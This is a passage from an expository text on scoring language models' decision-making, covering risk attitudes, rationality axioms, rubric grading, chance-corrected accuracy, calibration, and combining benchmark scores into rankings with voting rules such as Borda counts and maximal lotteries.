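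None of the leading commercial models closely resembled people. The highest correlation was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning models were close to the payoff maximiser and conversational models were not (see the section on building tests). People had a correlation of only 0.14 with the payoff maximiser, so a model could hardly match both. This correlation was probably low because the researchers had picked lotteries on which people are known to depart from payoff maximisation.

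Lists of past payoffs made the models match the payoff maximiser less closely, but made people match it more closely. The lists also made the leading models more like people. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the maximiser, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that effect.

Comparing a model's choices with those of the payoff maximiser measures how close the model is to risk neutrality, and a tester should label the result that way. Ge and colleagues describe the models closest to the payoff maximiser as more rational, which is too strong. The cautious chooser in the table maximises expected utility perfectly but agrees with the payoff maximiser on only one of the three pairs of gains.

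Scoring a system by its agreement with people rewards human errors. When the researchers fitted a psychological model to the group's choices, people's answers about losses came out as nearly random, so a system that answered those questions at random would have looked more human. Averages also hide differences between individuals. If 60 per cent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, the group average looks the same as that of one person who chooses A 60 per cent of the time.

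The raw choices are more trustworthy than the fitted numbers, since three pairs of lotteries can't determine four parameters. In the parameter for attitude to gains, values below 1 mean caution and values above 1 mean risk-seeking. GPT-5.1's estimate was 0.87, but the confidence interval printed for the same parameter is 1.28 to 1.35.

Bini and colleagues used categories instead of correlations, sorting each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people give) or neither. Among the older models they tested, the larger and more advanced versions gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. For instance, Claude 3 Opus agreed with the human majority on four of six preference questions, while the earlier Claude 2 agreed on one. The "neither" category is useful because a model that answers irrationally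 may have misread the question rather than copied people.

Some of the "irrational" answers are open to dispute. In one pair of questions, a person first receives $1,000 and chooses between a certain gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining another $1,000. In the other question, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions, so Bini and colleagues count switching between the safe and risky options as a clear violation of expected utility theory. But switching violates the theory only if nothing matters except the final amounts. If someone also cares about losing money they have already received, the two questions offer them different outcomes.

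### Grading the reasons

A tester can also ignore which answer a model chose and grade its explanation. A rubric lists the points that a good explanation should contain, and the score is the share of those points that a grader finds. For Newcomb's problem, a rubric might award one point for each of these:

- The answer states what each choice pays if the predictor is right and if it is wrong.
- It explains the argument that the money is already in the boxes.
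- It explains the argument that people who take one box usually leave richer.
- It identifies why causal and evidential decision theory disagree.

In Newcomb's problem, an answer that chooses one box and an answer that chooses both can each get four points. For a choice between a certain payment and a gamble, the rubric could give credit for mentioning the person's savings and attitude to risk. For a group decision, it could give credit for mentioning that the result depends on the voting rule, which the models in Du's experiment rarely did without prompting.

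The score means little unless different graders would give similar marks. The share of cases in which they agree is a poor guide, because two lenient graders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two graders each award a certain point to 80 of 100 answers, and their marks agree on 74. If their marks were unrelated, they would both award the point 64 per cent of the time and both withhold it 4 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 68 answers by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19, where 1 means perfect agreement, so these graders agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

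The evidence gives little reason to assume that graders agree. The language models that scored texts for Chetvergov and colleagues often disagreed. Fish and colleagues avoided graded text in their litmus tests, noting that human labels can be expensive and labels from language models can be unreliable. Those judgements concern values and trade-offs, not arguments about decision theory, so a tester should measure agreement separately for each point of a new rubric. Checking whether an answer mentions savings is probably much easier than checking whether it explains a philosophical disagreement correctly.

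Graders may also favour conclusions they share. To detect this, the tester can give graders pairs of answers with identical arguments but opposite conclusions. Long answers have an advantage too, because they can mention every consideration without weighing any of them. A good explanation may have little to do with how the model chose its answer. A model might set out both sides of Newcomb's problem and then pick whichever option came first, so the tester should still swap the options and check whether the choice changes.

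### Choosing a method by the purpose of the test

The right scoring method depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to catch malfunctions needs a different test from a researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents, even if both use the same questions.

| What the tester wants to know | Method | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system makes plain mistakes | Admissible set | Chance rate and number of refusals |
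| Whether its choices fit together | Patterns across linked questions | How often each pattern occurred |
| Whether it can apply a user's goal or rule | Named theory | The exact instruction |
| What it does when nobody states a goal | Position | Variation between wordings |
| Whether it can stand in for certain people | Reference group | Who they were and how much they disagreed |
| Whether it helps a user think through a dispute | Rubric for reasons | Agreement between graders |

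Some purposes need two methods. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that an AI agent should adopt the attitude to risk that best serves its user's goals. To test a financial assistant for this, the tester would first measure the assistant's attitude to risk when the client states none. The tester would then state a particular client's attitude and score the assistant's choices against it. An assistant might pass the second test but take far more risk than most clients want when they give no instructions. Its developer would then need to change the default or make sure the assistant asks clients about their attitude to risk.

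## Combining axiom scores into a report or a ranking

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on six axioms and got 72 scores. Someone choosing a model for a product will want a summary. A report card groups the scores by topic and keeps several for each model, while a ranking puts the models in a single order. Both require deciding which tests to include and how much each should count, and those decisions can change which model looks best.

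### STEER's report card

Users of STEER build their own report cards. They pick the elements of rationality, the subject areas, the range of difficulty and the scoring measure, and a website calculates the grades. Raman and colleagues also let users decide what deserves a good grade. Someone who wants a reliable adviser can reward rational answers, while a researcher who wants a stand-in for human subjects can reward human biases. However, a developer could try out rubrics until its own model ranks first, so a card is more convincing if the developer chose the rubric before seeing any results.

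The simplest measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Guessing does better on questions with fewer options, so STEER also has a "normalized accuracy". According to the paper in the conference proceedings, this is the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing, divided by the accuracy of guessing, and it lies between −1 and 1. That range is right only for questions with two options. With four options, guessing gets 25 per cent, so a perfect model would score 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a model with 70 per cent correct would score 1.8. The usual correction, which the previous section used for admissible sets, divides by 1 minus the guessing rate:

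(0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60.

Random guessing then scores 0 on average and a perfect set of answers scores 1, however many options there are. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark about supply and demand, gets the same result by awarding one point for each correct answer and, with four options, deducting a third of a point for each wrong one.

The printed formula would distort any average over different kinds of question. Suppose one model is perfect on a four-option test and guesses on a two-option test, and a second model does the reverse. The printed formula gives them averages of 1.5 and 0.5, while the usual formula gives both 0.5. The mistake may be only in the description, because Raman and colleagues say that GPT-4 Turbo's average of 0.33 means it closed a third of the gap between guessing and perfect answers, which is what the usual formula measures.

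GPT-4 Turbo's average exact-match accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than Llama 2 70B's, but its average normalized accuracy was only 0.04 higher. Correcting for chance can hardly explain this difference if both averages weight every question equally, so at least one of them probably doesn't.

STEER's third measure, expected calibration error, compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by the probability the model assigned to its top answer, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose one bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 95 per cent, of which 80 per cent are right, and another has 40 answers with an average confidence of 55 per cent, of which 60 per cent are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

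A model can have a low calibration error even if it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. If it gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent and is right a quarter of the time, its calibration error is 0. *STEER-ME* therefore adds the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability of each option and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). The model in this example scores 0.1875, and a model that always gives the correct option a probability of 100 per cent scores 0. Both measures require a correct answer, so a tester can't apply them to contested questions.

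Confidence is also hard to measure when a model gives most of its probability to tokens other than the answer labels. Suppose the four labels receive only 2 per cent in total, of which "A" gets 1.8. Scaling the labels up to 100 per cent makes the model look 90 per cent confident in A. *STEER-ME* instead splits the missing 98 per cent equally among the labels, which puts A at about 26 per cent. Both methods put the same label first, so the choice affects calibration but not accuracy.

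### Weak subjects and missing foundations

A model can have a good average and still do badly in one subject, so STEER also reports its lowest accuracy in any subject area. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, was most prone to the sunk cost fallacy when the project was medical. But the lowest of several scores partly reflects bad luck. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent in each of ten areas, and each area has 100 questions, its lowest score will average about 74 per cent. Comparing systems by their lowest scores is fair only if they are all tested on the same areas with the same number of questions.

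Testers can also check whether a model passes an advanced element while failing its prerequisites. They add up the differences between the model's score on the advanced element and its score on each prerequisite where it did worse. One advanced element is the repeated removal of dominated strategies, in which a player crosses out moves that no sensible player would make, then looks for more such moves among those that remain. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.067 on this but −0.121 on one of the prerequisites, choosing the best reply to a known move, so this pair adds 0.188 to the total.

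Raman and colleagues call this "dependency robustness", although a higher total is worse. Elements with many prerequisites can have larger totals, and a model that fails everything equally gets a perfect 0, so the number is useful only alongside the accuracy scores.

The check can also expose a bad test. Raman and colleagues found that models were better at finding Nash equilibria than at removing dominated strategies, though the second skill is supposed to be a foundation for the first. They concluded that their Nash equilibrium questions didn't properly cover games that players can solve by removing dominated strategies.

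Axiom tests have prerequisites too. For example, a model that always answers "A" can pass some transitivity tests, so a transitivity score means little unless the model also picks the same options when their positions are swapped.

### Why averages depend on the scale

Tak and colleagues summarised each model's results as the share of decision instances that satisfied the axioms. If their four axioms counted equally, and a continuity sweep passed only when every answer fitted, a model that tossed coins would score about 44 per cent. Correcting each axiom for chance before averaging solves this problem, but it also changes the weights, as in this invented example:

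| | Transitivity (chance rate 75%) | Same choice in both orders (chance rate 50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P, pass rate | 98% | 70% | 84% |
| System Q, pass rate | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| System P, corrected | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| System Q, corrected | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The correction reverses the ranking, putting P ahead of Q. It multiplies differences in transitivity by four and differences in the other test by two, which doubles the weight of transitivity relative to the other test. Expected utility theory doesn't determine whether transitivity should have this extra weight.

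### Tests as voters

A tester can avoid the problem of scales by using only each test's ranking of the systems. The tests are then voters, the systems are candidates, and the tester needs a voting rule. Arrow's theorem applies, so no rule that handles every possible set of test results can satisfy all of his conditions.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied this problem for ordinary AI benchmarks. Many leaderboards rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks, which gives the same ranking as the Borda count. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tasks rank three models, and then a fourth model, D, joins:

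| Number of tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before model D is added, A and B tie with ten wins each. Afterwards B leads 19 to 16, though the order of A and B is unchanged on every task. Adding a model tests the group version of menu independence, but win rates also violate Arrow's own condition. Majority voting wouldn't help, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

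Zhang and Hardt then measured how unstable real benchmarks were. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct labels in each task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task but keeps their order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They searched for the mix of label noise across tasks that changed the overall ranking most. The more the models' rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96.

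| Benchmark | Disagreement between tasks (0 to 1) | Pairs of models that the noise could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% |

In the worst case, where around 99 per cent of a task's labels could be random, one of the top 100 models on OpenLLM could move about 85 places. Even if noise could affect at most half of each task's labels, it could still reverse the order of 13 per cent of the pairs of models on OpenLLM.

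For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and looked for weaker models whose addition would reorder them. Disagreement and instability were again correlated, but less strongly (0.61). On one image benchmark, a model could move by half the length of the ranking, but this was only two places because the top fifth contained about five models.

Some disagreement between tests may arise because some models have had more practice than others at a type of task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that rankings on related benchmarks became more alike after every model had trained on the type of task. A developer can also train on the tests deliberately. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats this as election manipulation, in which a developer with a limited budget chooses which tests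 to train on so that its model comes first. A developer could try to manipulate a ranking based on axiom tests in the same way.

### When a consistent ranking exists

Arrow's theorem assumes that the tests could rank the systems in any way at all, but real tests often agree. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined three patterns of agreement that guarantee a consistent majority ranking:

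- *Single-peaked*: the systems fit on one line, and each test ranks them lower the further they are from its favourite.
- *Group-separable*: any set of three or more systems contains a smaller group that each test places either entirely above or entirely below the others.
- *Distance-restricted*: any two tests disagree about at most one pair of systems.

With any of these patterns, majority voting also meets the rest of Arrow's conditions. The first two patterns require an odd number of tests.

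Axiom scores could be single-peaked if they depended on how decisively a model chooses. Suppose a menu independence test gives its highest score to the least decisive of three models, a test of repeated answers gives its highest score to the most decisive, and a third test gives its highest score to the one in between. The middle model then beats each of the others on two of the three tests.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns in results for 23 language models, now old, on the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU. Their voters were six measures, four of accuracy and two of efficiency (running time and length of output). On formal logic, three of the measures produced a cycle:

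| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Running time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

A search found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but the cycles were not typical. The researchers combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measures. Of these 3,486 combinations, 40.9 per cent were single-peaked in every subject, 34.7 per cent were group-separable and 13.2 per cent were distance-restricted. In 46.5 per cent, at least one of these patterns held in every subject. A majority ranking can be consistent even when none of the patterns holds. It was consistent in 94 per cent of individual cases, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings.

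The results depended heavily on how similar the measures were:

| Three measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The four accuracy measures are nearly the same, differing mainly in how much extra text or formatting they allow in an answer. This fits Zhang and Hardt's finding that rankings are most dependable when the tests repeat one another. Axiom tests are designed to measure different things, so the bottom row is probably the better guide to them. Sixty of the 83 sets contained only three to five models, and the patterns were rarer in larger sets.

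Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for the three patterns first. If none holds, the tester checks whether the majority ranking is consistent anyway, then whether one system beats all the others. If none does, the tester reports a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. Of 80 datasets from the machine learning site OpenML, only four showed one of the patterns, but 40 had a consistent ranking. Another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

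A consistent ranking can still depend partly on chance. When the researchers redrew the MMLU questions at random, the same model came first in 87 per cent of samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76 per cent.

### Maximal lotteries and partial rankings

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) recommend ranking AI agents with maximal lotteries, the random voting method discussed earlier for group decisions. Their version finds the maximal lottery, gives first place to every agent the lottery might select, removes those agents and repeats the process for the next place. On AgentBench, which has eight tasks such as web shopping and using databases, GPT-4 came first and a single model held each of the next five places. ChatGLM and Google's text-bison-001 tied for seventh.

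Of the nine voting methods in the study, only maximal lotteries always select a system that beats every other when one exists, keep a winner that two separate groups of tests agree on, and resist distortion from copies of the same system. Such copies can badly skew Elo ratings. In one example, agent A beats agent C in 90 per cent of matches, but the ratings imply only 63 per cent when the data include ten copies of a third agent.

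With maximal lotteries, each copy of a test acts as an extra vote, so a ranking based on five transitivity tests and one test of mixture independence is mostly a ranking by transitivity. Lanctot and colleagues consider repeating tests a useful way for testers to set weights. Nash averaging ignores duplicate tests, but it based its ranking of the AgentBench models on only two of the eight tasks.

Even a consistent ranking can serve some users badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example in which 40 per cent of users dislike every model near the top. The risk is greater for axiom scores that reflect attitudes some users want and others don't, such as a willingness to leave options unranked.

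A more cautious approach is to rank one system above another only if it scores at least as high on every relevant test and higher on at least one. This needs no weights, and adding a new system can't reverse the order of the existing ones. It leaves many pairs unranked, including P and Q in the earlier example, but readers who know which test matters more to them can decide those cases themselves.

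### A checklist for published axiom tests

1. Does each question have a correct answer? Look for a stated goal. An overall score that combines questions with and without one, like Tak and colleagues', mixes following instructions with having stable preferences.
2. Which condition did the researchers measure? The pass rule is a better guide than the name, especially for "independence" and "completeness".
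3. What would a random model score? It also helps to work out the score of a model that always picks the first option.
4. Did the researchers swap the order and the labels of the options? They should report the results for each order before averaging them.
5. How often did they ask each question? If the answers vary, the researchers should also state how strongly they must favour one option to count as a preference, a standard that *Do large language models rank moral values?* considers necessary.
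6. Does the scoring formula work? A chance-corrected score should be 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a random one. The report should also explain how it counts refusals and answers of "indifferent".
7. What does the headline number combine? It may cover different wordings, axioms or subject areas, each with its own weight. If removing one test or one rival system changes the winner, the separate scores are more informative than the ranking.
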